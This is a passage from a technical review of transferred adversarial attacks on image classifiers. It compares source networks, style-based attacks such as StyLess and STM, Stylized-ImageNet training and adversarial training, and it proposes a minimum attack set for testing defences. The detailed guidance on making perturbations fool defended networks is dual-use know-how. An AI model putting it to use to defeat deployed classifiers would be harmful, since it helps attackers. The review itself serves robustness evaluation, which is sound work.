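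These gains may not come from matching the data distribution. The first term of the new loss shrinks the source's input gradient, which can also make a network slightly robust. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 61.1%, and adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues compared their source with ones fine-tuned by data augmentation and by distillation, which copies the outputs of other networks, but a comparison with a slightly robust source would have been more informative.

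StyLess, the attack that Liang and Xiao propose, leaves the source's weights alone and varies its internal style features. The mean and spread of each channel in an early layer carry much of an image's style, such as its colours, textures and lighting. StyLess inserts a layer that removes the image's own mean $\mu(h)$ and spread $\sigma(h)$ from each channel $h$ and substitutes others:

$$h' = \sigma\,\frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \mu$$

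The attack takes the new values $\mu$ and $\sigma$ mostly from a randomly chosen image, mixes in a little of the original image's statistics, and rescales the result at random. It keeps an altered copy of the network only if that copy still classifies the clean image correctly. At each step, it adds the gradients of ten such copies to the original network's gradient.

Adding StyLess to momentum, resizing and translation averaging raised the attack's success rate against the defended Inception-v3 in the table from 69.2% to 89.6%, with ResNet-50 as the only source network. But StyLess needs eleven gradients per step instead of one, so some of the gain may come from averaging more gradients rather than from changing the style. In one test against the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, using one or two altered copies did slightly worse than using none.

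Ge and colleagues' style transfer method, STM, passes the current adversarial image through a network that repaints it in a random style. The source network can misclassify a repainted image and give a misleading gradient, so they first fine-tune the repainting network until several classifiers still recognise its output. They then mix each repainted image with the original, add random noise, and average the gradients over several versions. They add the perturbation to the original image, so the final image is not repainted. They report an average success rate on adversarially trained networks 7.45 points above that of the best earlier attacks based on transforming the input.

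STM is a natural attack to try on a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, because it computes its gradients on images somewhat like the repainted photographs in that set. StyLess is also a natural choice. But the results above come from adversarially trained targets, so they don't show that either attack has a special advantage on a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

### What a robust source changes

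According to Jiang and Chen, Springer and co-authors showed in 2021 that slightly robust source networks produce targeted adversarial examples that transfer better. Salman and colleagues had already published ResNet-50s that differ only in the budget used in adversarial training, which makes the effect easy to check. Jiang and Chen ran the momentum attack on six of these networks, with and without random resizing, and tested the resulting examples on a standard Swin-B. They used 500 images and an attack budget of 16/255.

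| Budget in the source's training | Momentum | Momentum and resizing |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Adversarially training the source with a budget of half a brightness step more than doubled the success of the momentum attack. Stronger training undid nearly all of the gain, and the source trained at 8/255 did worse than a standard source with resizing. According to a 2024 analysis that Jiang and Chen cite, adversarial training smooths the source, which helps transfer, but strong adversarial training also makes its gradients less like those of other networks.

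In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested many more architectures. They adversarially trained 36 of them with a budget of 2/255, then picked four small ones as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Their attack combines momentum with integrated gradients, which average the source's gradient over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. They applied it to 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

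| | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Examples from standard sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Examples from adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets kept about three quarters of their clean accuracy on examples from standard sources, but only about a fifth on examples from adversarially trained sources. Every adversarially trained source reduced every one of these targets to 27.8% accuracy or lower, while no standard source brought any of them below 38.8%. The section on adversarially trained networks discusses how closely the source and target should match in robustness.

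On standard targets, the robust sources' advantage was only about six points, and standard sources did better on some targets from their own family. For example, DenseNet-201's accuracy fell to 8.5% on examples from a standard DenseNet-121, but only to 12.0% on examples from the adversarially trained version. The same happened with the small and large EfficientNets and the small and large vision transformers. An attacker who knows the family of a standard target may therefore do better with a standard source.

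Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage of robust sources to the features that adversarial training favours. For a picture of an ostrich, the standard DenseNet-121 relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Other networks also depend on those body parts, so a perturbation that disrupts these features should transfer well. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a few example images.

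The large perturbation budget limits how far these results apply to defended networks in general. The attack could change each pixel by eight times as much as the targets were trained to withstand, and PGD with full access to the networks cut most of the adversarially trained ones to between 5% and 13% accuracy at only 5/255. Adversarial examples made on a robust source fooled these targets, while those made on a standard source mostly didn't. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained at a larger budget would lose as much accuracy, or whether the gap between sources would be as wide at 4/255.

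### When random resizing helps and when it hurts

Resizing helped the standard source in the sweep above and hurt all the robust ones. Jiang and Chen call this the scissors effect because the two success rates move apart as the probability of resizing rises. In their main test, with 1,000 images and four standard targets, always resizing raised the standard ResNet-50's average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% and lowered the adversarially trained version's from 76.0% to 65.7%. The rates moved in the same directions on every target. They then added resizing to ten published attacks and tested them on Swin-B. The success rate fell for all ten attacks from the robust source and rose for nine from the standard one, though many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

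The proposed explanation starts with noise in the gradient. Adding random noise of up to 1/255 to an image turned the standard ResNet-50's gradient considerably, with an average cosine similarity to the original gradient of 0.64, compared with 0.98 for the adversarially trained version. Combining gradients from many resized copies averages out the standard source's noise, but the robust source has little noise to remove. With either source, shrinking an image also blurs fine detail and bends the gradient away from its original direction. A separate test of resizing and shifting the image supports this. On robust sources, resizing led to a loss of 9.7 points, and shifting to a loss of only 2.3.

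One network, the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, doesn't fit this mechanism. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, so resizing should have helped it, but it lost 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen therefore present the mechanism as a possible explanation and the effect itself as their main claim.

They also measured how often the gradients' signs agree, which is the quantity in the first-order formula. Resizing changed this agreement at the unaltered image, but that change didn't predict which images would switch between success and failure. The change averaged over all ten steps was moderately predictive for each of the eight pairs of networks they examined. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining each step than for predicting the outcome from the first one.

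The main ImageNet targets were undefended, which is the largest gap in this evidence for testing a defence. On CIFAR-10, resizing cost the same robust source 6.8 points on a standard target but gained it 0.1 on an adversarially trained one. Switching resizing off may therefore not strengthen an attack on a defended target, so a tester has to try both settings.

Whether a standard or a robust source works better can also depend on the budget. At 4/255, the standard source with resizing succeeded on 47.1% of images, while the robust source succeeded on 34.9% without resizing and 32.0% with it. The advantage of robust sources at 16/255, seen earlier in the 78.5% from an adversarially trained Swin-B, doesn't necessarily hold at the smaller budget.

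### A minimum set for a defender's test

No single source or attack is strongest in all these comparisons. The set below covers the cases in which a smaller test would have missed a weakness.

| Source | Attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 together, all standard | Momentum, resizing and translation averaging |
| ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 0.5/255 or 1/255 | Momentum, once with resizing and once without |
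| A network adversarially trained about as strongly as the target | Momentum, once with resizing and once without |
| Standard ResNet-50 | The same three techniques plus StyLess |

This makes six runs at each budget, or twelve for 16/255 and 4/255 together. The three standard networks represent an attacker who downloads common models and knows nothing about the defence. The results at 4/255 show why robust sources can't replace them. The slightly robust ResNet-50 was the best single source in the sweep at 16/255, and its weights are public. The strongly trained source is included because attacks from standard sources miss most of the weaknesses of adversarially trained targets. If the target has no adversarial training, the tester can drop the strongly trained source and save two runs.

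StyLess matters most for defences that reduce a network's use of texture. It suits a minimum set better than STM because it needs no separate repainting network. DRA is missing only because fine-tuning its source network takes 160 hours. Its published results are strong enough that anyone publishing a claim that a classifier resists transferred attacks should fine-tune a source or obtain one that is already fine-tuned.

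The tester should first run every attack on a standard network and compare the result with a published result. Jiang and Chen used two software libraries to run nominally the same momentum attack from the same robust ResNet-50 to the same Swin-B. The success rate was 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with the other, because their defaults for the number of steps, step size and image preprocessing differ.

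## Networks trained to rely less on texture

Changing each pixel by at most 16/255 can cover a cat's fur with fine patterns, but it can't move the cat's outline. This is the main reason to expect a network that relies on shape to resist adversarial examples.

The term "SIN-trained" covers both networks trained only on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) images and networks trained on those images plus ordinary photographs. The two kinds behave very differently under transferred attacks.

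### How stylised training works

Geirhos and colleagues gave ImageNet photographs the style of paintings using AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation), a fast style-transfer method. One network turns the photograph and a painting into feature maps. AdaIN then gives each channel of the photograph's maps the mean and spread of the same channel in the painting's maps, and a second network turns the altered maps back into an image. Strong and weak responses stay roughly where they were, so a photographed cat keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur. StyLess makes the same kind of substitution inside a source network.

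Each photograph took the style of one painting, picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept its original label. Since the painting has nothing to do with the label, texture is no longer a useful clue. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of stylised images. A full ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 79.0% on them.

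They then trained ResNet-50 in three ways. The first network was trained only on SIN, for 60 passes. The second was trained on a mix of SIN and ImageNet, for 45 passes through the combined set, which is twice as large. The third was the second network after 60 more passes on ImageNet alone. The corruption error in the table is averaged over 15 everyday distortions such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

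| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard) | 76.1% | 92.9% | 76.7 |
| SIN only | 60.2% | 82.6% | 77.3 |
| SIN with ImageNet | 74.6% | 92.1% | 69.3 |
| SIN with ImageNet, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 93.3% | 73.8 |

The rise in shape choices described earlier was measured on the SIN-only network, which loses 16 points of clean accuracy. All three networks, including the SIN-only one, started from the weights of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because that worked better than starting from random weights.

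Networks trained on stylised images are still sensitive to fine detail. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet handled noise better than the standard network but blur worse, with an error of 88.8 for defocus blur, compared with 74.7. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network relies on sharp edges. An attacker who can't move an outline may still be able to weaken it or add false ones nearby.

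### Labels that credit both cues

Ignoring texture makes it harder to distinguish objects with similar shapes, such as lemons and oranges. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, found that a shape-biased network did well on obelisks but badly on fur coats, while a texture-biased network did well on brain coral but badly on trolleybuses, whose sides carry varied advertisements. They wanted a network that uses both shape and texture.

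Their training images take the shape from one photograph and the texture from another, such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. If $y_s$ is the label of the photograph that supplies the shape and $y_t$ the label of the one that supplies the texture, the new image gets the label

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

With $\gamma = 1$ only shape counts, and training produces a shape-biased network. With $\gamma = 0$ only texture counts. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.8, so the loss on the chimpanzee image is

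$$-0.8 \log p(\text{chimpanzee}) - 0.2 \log p(\text{lemon})$$

The loss is lowest when the network gives chimpanzee a probability of 0.8 and lemon 0.2. A network that ignores either cue can't reliably produce those probabilities.

The style transfer is also gentler than in SIN, because it moves the feature maps only halfway towards the second photograph's style. The network trains on ordinary photographs as well as new mixed images generated during training. It keeps separate normalisation statistics for the two kinds of image and uses those for ordinary photographs in testing. Unlike SIN-only training, this training slightly improves clean accuracy, from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for the deeper ResNet-152.

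### White-box results

Li and colleagues also attacked several ResNet-50s with one-step FGSM, using each network's own gradient and a budget of 16/255. Two of the comparison networks were trained on images varied in other ways. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of a photograph, and DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through altered image-processing networks. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another, and MoEx swaps the means and spreads of features between photographs.

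| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on stylised images | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| SIN only | 60.2% | 56.2% | 5.6% |
| Debiased | 76.9% | 17.4% | 27.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| CutMix and MoEx | 79.0% | 5.0% | 41.0% |

In the last two columns, the network that was best on stylised images did worst under attack, and vice versa. If relying on shape protected a network, the two columns should rise together. Debiased training did improve accuracy under attack, and it helped ResNet-152 even more, raising its accuracy from 25.2% to 39.6%. But the success of CutMix and MoEx suggests that mixing images and labels can produce this kind of gain without making a network better at recognising shapes.

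FGSM is also a weak white-box attack. A network can do well against it because its loss surface curves enough to make a single large step fail, while an attack that takes more steps may still succeed. The debiased network's 27.4% against FGSM therefore doesn't show how it would do against PGD or a transferred attack.

An experiment with three-step PGD gave similar results for SIN. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50s trained in different ways, using two perturbation budgets. At the smaller budget, the standard network kept 52.1% accuracy, the SIN-only network 39.6% and the jointly trained network 53.9%. At the larger budget, they kept 34.7%, 25.5% and 38.5%, respectively.

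These budgets, 3/32 and 3/16, almost certainly limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A standard network would be unlikely to still classify half its images correctly if every pixel could change by 3/32, or about 24/255. A perturbation of length 3/32 changes each value in a 224×224 colour image by about 0.06 brightness steps (root mean square), so the test covers only tiny perturbations.

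The SIN-only network did worst partly because it was less accurate to begin with. If the networks had the clean accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues report, they kept similar shares of that accuracy under the smaller attack: 66% for the SIN-only network, 68% for the standard one and 72% for the jointly trained one.

The white-box results show no sign that SIN-only training shrinks the network's gradient. If such a network resists transferred attacks, the more likely reason is that its gradient points in different directions from the source model's. An attacker could overcome that by choosing a better source model.

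### Attacks computed on an edge detector

A shape-biased network should be most vulnerable to an attack on outlines. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, computed such attacks on HED, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel lies on an edge. HED is built on VGG-16 and was trained further on photographs in which people had marked the boundaries.

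The attacks take ten momentum steps with a budget of 16/255, and they differ in how they change HED's edge map. The untargeted attack pushes the map away from HED's map of the clean photograph. The suppression attack pushes every pixel towards "no edge", and the activation attack pushes them all towards "edge". The strongest version of the activation attack also randomly resizes the image on about half of the steps.

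These perturbations fool classifiers even though no classifier is used to compute them. On the ImageNet validation set, the activation attack with resizing cut VGG-16's accuracy from 71.3% to 14.3% and ResNet-152's from 78.0% to 43.7%. To test whether any noise of that size would do the same, Cosgrove and Yuille shuffled the pixels of the perturbation from the activation attack without resizing. ResNet-50's accuracy was 71.4% with the shuffled perturbation and 37.2% with the original, so the drop depends on how the pixels are arranged.

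They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained jointly on SIN and ImageNet, but did not test a network trained only on SIN. The last two columns give the share of clean accuracy that each network lost.

| Attack on HED | Standard | SIN with ImageNet | Loss, standard | Loss, SIN with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.1% | – | – |
| Untargeted | 46.2% | 41.0% | 39% | 45% |
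| Suppression | 45.5% | 51.8% | 40% | 30% |
| Activation with resizing | 35.0% | 48.8% | 54% | 34% |

Joint training raised accuracy under the suppression and activation attacks but lowered it under the untargeted attack. An attacker who knew these results would use activation on the standard network and the untargeted attack on the jointly trained one, reducing their accuracy to 35.0% and 41.0% respectively. Joint training therefore improved worst-case accuracy by 6 points, less than half of the 14-point gain against activation. With 50,000 images, sampling error is less than half a point either way. But the comparison used only one network of each kind, and a second training run might have given somewhat different results.

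Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that the untargeted attack damages shape more than the other two, which would explain why it hurts a shape-biased network most. But they infer this from the same accuracies it is meant to explain, and they call the jointly trained network shape-biased because of its training, without measuring its bias. One of their own measurements is weak evidence against this, because the untargeted attack disturbed edges slightly less than the others did. On a scale where 1 means an image's edges are unchanged, it scored 0.34, suppression 0.32 and activation without resizing 0.30. The scale is also affected by fine texture, so it can't settle the question.

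The paper also reports that edge attacks transfer much better than attacks computed on classifiers. Momentum attacks computed on ResNet-34 left ResNet-50 with 67.9% accuracy, and those computed on VGG-16 left it with 71.4%, no lower than with shuffled noise. These attacks seem unusually weak, since Zhu and colleagues used the same budget and number of steps, and their momentum attacks computed on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-50 on 74.2% of images. Edge detectors may still be useful sources, but their advantage over classifiers is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

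### Attacks computed on standard classifiers

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) tested SIN-only and jointly trained networks separately. Their targeted attack, TTP, trains a generator for each target label. The generator alters a photograph, and a clipping step keeps the changes within the budget. During training, the source network processes these altered photographs and real images of the target category, and the generator learns to make the source's outputs for the two sets match. It also trains on cropped, rotated and recoloured photographs so that the patterns it adds don't depend on one exact view. Once trained, the generator attacks each image in a single pass, without optimising it from scratch.

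The table gives the share of images that received the chosen label, averaged over ten labels. TTP used almost the whole ImageNet validation set for each label. The DRA column comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran 300 steps of PGD on a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned to follow the data distribution. All the targets are ResNet-50s, and Naseer and colleagues measured the clean accuracies.

| Target's training | Clean accuracy | TTP, ResNet-50 source, 16/255 | TTP, four ResNets, 16/255 | TTP, four ResNets, 32/255 | DRA, ResNet-50 source, 16/255 |
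|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.5% | 73.1% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| SIN with ImageNet | 74.6% | 87.4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 97.4% |
| SIN only | 60.2% | 30.2% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 | 73.7% | 4.6% | 14.2% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 34.2% | 24.2% |

Joint training gave no visible protection. TTP from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded on 87.4% of images against the jointly trained network, compared with 80.6% against an undefended ResNet-152. SIN-only training did help, with 100 labels as well as with ten. With 100 labels, TTP succeeded on 31.0% of images against the SIN-only network, compared with 75.7% against ResNet-152.

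The SIN-only network would have looked almost immune if tested only with the earlier attacks. On a smaller set of images at 16/255, the best of the eight iterative attacks that Naseer and colleagues compared produced the chosen label 5.0% of the time on the SIN-only network and 48.3% of the time on a standard DenseNet-121.

SIN-only training also protected a VGG-16. With ResNet-50 as the source, TTP's success rate fell from 78.8% on the standard VGG-16 to 30.3% on the SIN-only one. Part of the fall could reflect a worse classifier, because a network that often fails to recognise a real goose may also fail to recognise goose-like patterns. But lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain all of the protection. The SIN-only VGG-16 classifies 52.3% of clean photographs correctly, well above the attack's 30.3% success rate, while on the standard VGG-16 the attack's success rate was higher than the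 clean accuracy of 71.6%.

Protection varied widely between target labels. The attack success rate fell only from 84.1% to 69.6% when the target was "goose", but from 56.7% to 1.3% when it was "grey owl". Perhaps standard networks recognise the owl mainly by its plumage, which the SIN-only network does not use, or the SIN-only network may rarely predict "grey owl" for any image. A test on only a few labels could have shown anything from weak to almost complete protection.

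Light adversarial training gave better protection than SIN-only training, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. The network trained at 0.5/255 lost 2.4 points, compared with 16 for SIN-only training, and TTP from ResNet-50 succeeded against it on only 4.6% of images. At an attack budget of 32/255, however, TTP from four ResNets did about equally well against both networks. The network trained at 1/255 remained clearly more resistant than the SIN-only network at every budget.

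Both papers also tested two ResNet-50s trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. At 16/255, TTP from ResNet-50 succeeded on 45.4% of images against the network trained with the smaller budget and 2.0% against the one trained with the larger budget, while DRA succeeded on 94.9% and 59.4%. Naseer and colleagues give the training budgets as 0.1 and 0.5, while Zhu and colleagues give 0.05 and 0.1, but their TTP results are identical, so one of the papers has probably mislabelled the networks. Zhu and colleagues also list ResNet-50 as the source for those TTP results, but Naseer and colleagues obtained the same results from four ResNets.

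The defences rank in a similar order in the untargeted results from Zhu and colleagues. The table shows attacks computed on ResNet-50 at 16/255. The SGM attack gives more weight to gradients flowing through the source model's skip connections.

| Target's training | PGD | Momentum | SGM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 39.6% | 64.3% | 72.6% | 98.3% |
| SIN with ImageNet | 84.3% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
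| SIN only | 34.4% | 57.0% | 49.7% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 | 3.6% | 27.5% | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 2.9% | 17.9% | 5.4% | 63.2% |

These figures make the SIN-only network look weaker than it is. Zhu and colleagues filtered the images using only their source networks, so the SIN-only network's errors on clean images count as successful attacks. If it misclassified 20% of the clean images, PGD's 34.4% would mean a real success rate of about 18%. The same correction would barely change DRA's 98.1%.

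This problem largely doesn't affect the targeted results, where DRA still made the SIN-only network give the chosen label on 88.6% of images. An attack from a well-chosen source can therefore get past this defence, even though the attacker has never seen the network or a stylised image.

### Shape bias or distance from the source?

The SIN-only network differs from a standard source network in more than shape bias. Its training after the initial stage included no ordinary photographs, so it may differ greatly, and in many ways, from networks trained on ImageNet. The jointly trained network probably stayed closer to them because it continued to train on those photographs.

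Changing the source model helps separate these explanations. The table combines two sets of results from Zhu and colleagues, all with ResNet-50 targets and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Simple is an iterative targeted attack, run here for 300 steps.

| Attack and source | Standard | SIN with ImageNet | AugMix | SIN only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-50 | white-box | 84.3% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
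| PGD, ResNet-152 | 72.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 29.8% |
| PGD, DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 45.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| PGD, DenseNet-201 | 70.7% | 50.8% | 39.1% | 34.0% |
| Simple, ResNet-50 | white-box | 67.1% | 23.1% | 4.3% |
| Simple, DenseNet-121 | 41.7% | 17.8% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Simple, VGG-19 | 13.6% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

PGD fooled the jointly trained network on 84.3% of images when the source was ResNet-50, but on only 45% to 51% with the other sources. This is probably because the network was still similar to that source. Its joint training started from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and the source was a publicly available ResNet-50 that may well have had the same weights. The SIN-only network had the same starting point, but its fooling rates hardly depend on the source, so training without ordinary photographs seems to have removed most of the similarity.

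Joint training appears to protect against attacks from the other three sources. PGD fooled the jointly trained network on 18 to 22 percentage points fewer images than the standard one. Another of Zhu and colleagues' tables gives 58.2% instead of 63.2% for PGD from DenseNet-121 to the standard ResNet-50, but this discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the two networks. Joint training also helped in two out of three cases against the edge-detector attacks, which also came from an unrelated source. It therefore seems useful despite its poor results against ResNet-50, but it may not protect against attacks from a close relative.

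Shape bias is still not the obvious explanation for the gain. AugMix uses no style transfer, and with the same three sources it lowered PGD's success by 31 to 38 points. AugMix is an imperfect control because it may make a network rely a little more on shape. When combined with DeepAugment, it also improved accuracy on stylised images. But if shape bias explained the gain, a network trained on a million stylised images should resist better than one trained on none.

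The gain from joint training also disappears against a better attack. When Zhu and colleagues ran the targeted version of DRA with DenseNet-121 as the source, it succeeded on 92.4% of images against the standard ResNet-50, 92.9% against the jointly trained one, and 78.8% against the SIN-only network. This fits the idea that joint training mainly turns the target's gradient away from those of ordinary sources. SIN-only training seems to do this more strongly, but it also lowers accuracy a lot.

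Robust networks tend to rely more on shape, but that could be a result of their robustness. Utrera and colleagues tested a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on stylised images that neither had trained on. The adversarially trained network scored 20.1% and the standard one 11.4%, so adversarial training can make a network less dependent on texture. This doesn't show that reducing texture dependence will make a network robust, and the SIN-only network's white-box results suggest that it won't.

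Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, express the idea of distance as a bound. Let an attack's error on a network be the share of adversarial images that don't receive the chosen label. Leaving out a small statistical term,

$$\text{error on the target} \le \text{error on the source} + \text{largest disagreement}$$

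Here the largest disagreement is the greatest share of those images on which any two classifiers in a given set can differ. The set must include both the source and the target. If an attack fails against the source on 5% of images, and no two classifiers in the set differ on more than 20%, the attack fails against the target on at most 25%.

Their attack, M3D, is designed to reduce that disagreement. It trains a generator against two source networks, which continue training alongside it to disagree as much as possible about the attacked images while still classifying clean ones correctly. The researchers report better targeted transfer than earlier attacks in a wide range of settings.

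The bound guarantees little about how well the attack works against a SIN-only network, though the attack could still succeed. The set is supposed to contain classifiers that do well on ImageNet. Widening it to include one with 60.2% accuracy would let in so many different classifiers that the largest disagreement might be close to 100%. M3D's two source models also start from ordinary ImageNet weights, and nothing in the method pushes either one to rely on shape when it disagrees with the other.

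Li and colleagues' training method would allow a cleaner test of the shape explanation. Their shape-biased, texture-biased and debiased networks all train on the same mixture of ordinary and mixed images, and differ only in how the mixed images are labelled. If shape bias blocks transfer, attacks from an ordinary source network should succeed least on the shape-biased network and most on the texture-biased one. If the resistance comes from training on unfamiliar images, all three should resist about equally well. The experiment would also need a standard network trained for as long on ordinary photographs, since longer training alone might make a network less similar to the source.

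A test of a jointly trained network should include at least one attack computed on the standard network from which its training began, and one computed on an unrelated network. A test of a SIN-only network should include an attack computed on another SIN-only network, because any attacker can download the weights that Geirhos and colleagues published. Both tests should also include StyLess and STM, which appeared in 2023, after all the experiments in this section. The success rates above may therefore understate what an attacker can now do.

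## Adversarially trained networks

Networks given even light adversarial training resisted targeted transfer attacks better than networks given stylised training. But "adversarial training" covers two procedures that give very different protection, and many published success rates against "adversarially trained" targets were measured on networks trained with the weaker one.

### The training objective

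Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image within a budget. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted white-box attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with PGD. Each update has four steps:

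1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run several steps of PGD on these images against the network's current weights.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, discard the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

An update with ten PGD steps takes eleven backward passes instead of one. Reusing old adversarial examples would save time, but those examples exploit weaknesses the network may no longer have.

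A first-order approximation shows why this training should also help against transferred attacks. For a small budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so adversarial training acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients. The penalty is the most that any small perturbation can add to the loss, whichever network the attacker used to compute the perturbation. In the earlier four-pixel example, the penalty is 0.7ε.

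### Training on other networks' examples

One-step examples are much cheaper than PGD. But training a network only on its own one-step examples can cause the gradient masking described earlier.

Tramèr and co-authors proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2018 to avoid the problem. The method starts with several standard networks that are already trained and freezes their weights. Each training batch mixes clean images with one-step adversarial examples, computed on either one of the frozen networks or the network in training. Since the network in training can't change the frozen networks' gradients, it has to learn to classify the examples computed on them correctly.

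This procedure simulates a transferred attack during training, so the resulting networks were a natural choice for papers on transfer. Papers probably also used them because their weights were public and multi-step training on ImageNet took a great deal of compute at the time. Liang and Xiao still used three of these networks in 2023 and described them as widely used. A name like "IncV3-ens3" can mislead, because the network is a single Inception-v3 and the 3 is the number of networks that supplied its training examples.

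One-step examples from a few standard networks cover only a small part of what an attacker can use. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) summarises earlier results against defended targets. Attacks using momentum alone succeeded on less than 16% of images, momentum with resizing on more than 40%, and a version that averaged over translations on about 60%. These figures come from different experiments, but success rates kept rising. By 2023, Liang and Xiao had combined all three techniques with three standard source networks and fooled two of the ensemble-trained networks on 92.7% and 80.7% of images at 16/255.

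Multi-step training protects much better against nearly the same attack. With a single standard ResNet-50 as the source, the three techniques fooled those two ensemble-trained networks on 69.2% and 54.6% of images. Djilani and colleagues ran the same techniques, with the same 50 iterations and 16/255 perturbation limit, against a ResNet-50 trained on its own multi-step adversarial examples, and fooled it on about 20%. They used a standard WideResNet-50 as the source and different test images, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap, since both attacks fooled standard targets on at least 90% of images.

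### Attacks from standard sources

The main experiments in *RobustBlack* (revised in February 2026) test whether recent black-box attacks work on networks designed to withstand strong white-box ones. The abstract mentions 13 attacks and eight defences, though the tables cover nine defended networks. Nine of the 13 attacks rely purely on transfer. The other four query the target, so their results don't measure transfer alone.

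Djilani and colleagues used 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's answer, so an image the network already misclassified counted only if the attack changed the wrong label. In the table, both targets are ResNet-50s, and the source for the first four attacks is a standard WideResNet-50. LGV retrains the source briefly at a high learning rate and attacks a collection of the resulting networks. TREMBA learns a generator from four standard networks and then uses the target's outputs to guide its search.

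| Attack | Standard target, 4/255 | Robust target, 4/255 | Standard target, 16/255 | Robust target, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| + resizing | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| + translation averaging | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

Another table in the paper gives 2.9% instead of 1.3% for LGV against the robust target at 4/255. Both figures are far below its 90.1% against the standard network. Translation averaging again improved attacks on the robust target, but here it weakened attacks on the standard one.

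Running the transferred attacks for longer helped only slightly. At 16/255, five times as many iterations raised momentum's success on the robust target from 10.5% to 12.7% and LGV's from 15.2% to 16.4%. Querying the target helped more. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that lower the target's confidence. With up to 1,000 queries per image, it fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 16% of images at 4/255. A low transfer rate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do if the service returns confidence scores.

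Wang, Zheng and colleagues obtained similar results with seven newer or differently designed attacks. In transfer from a standard ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one at 4/255, PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images, FAP and P2FA on 0.6% each, MEF on 1.2%, BFA on 1.6%, AWT on 2.0% and OPS on 2.2%. Each attack succeeded on between 2 and 11 of the 500 images, too few to rank the attacks.

### White-box robustness and transfer resistance

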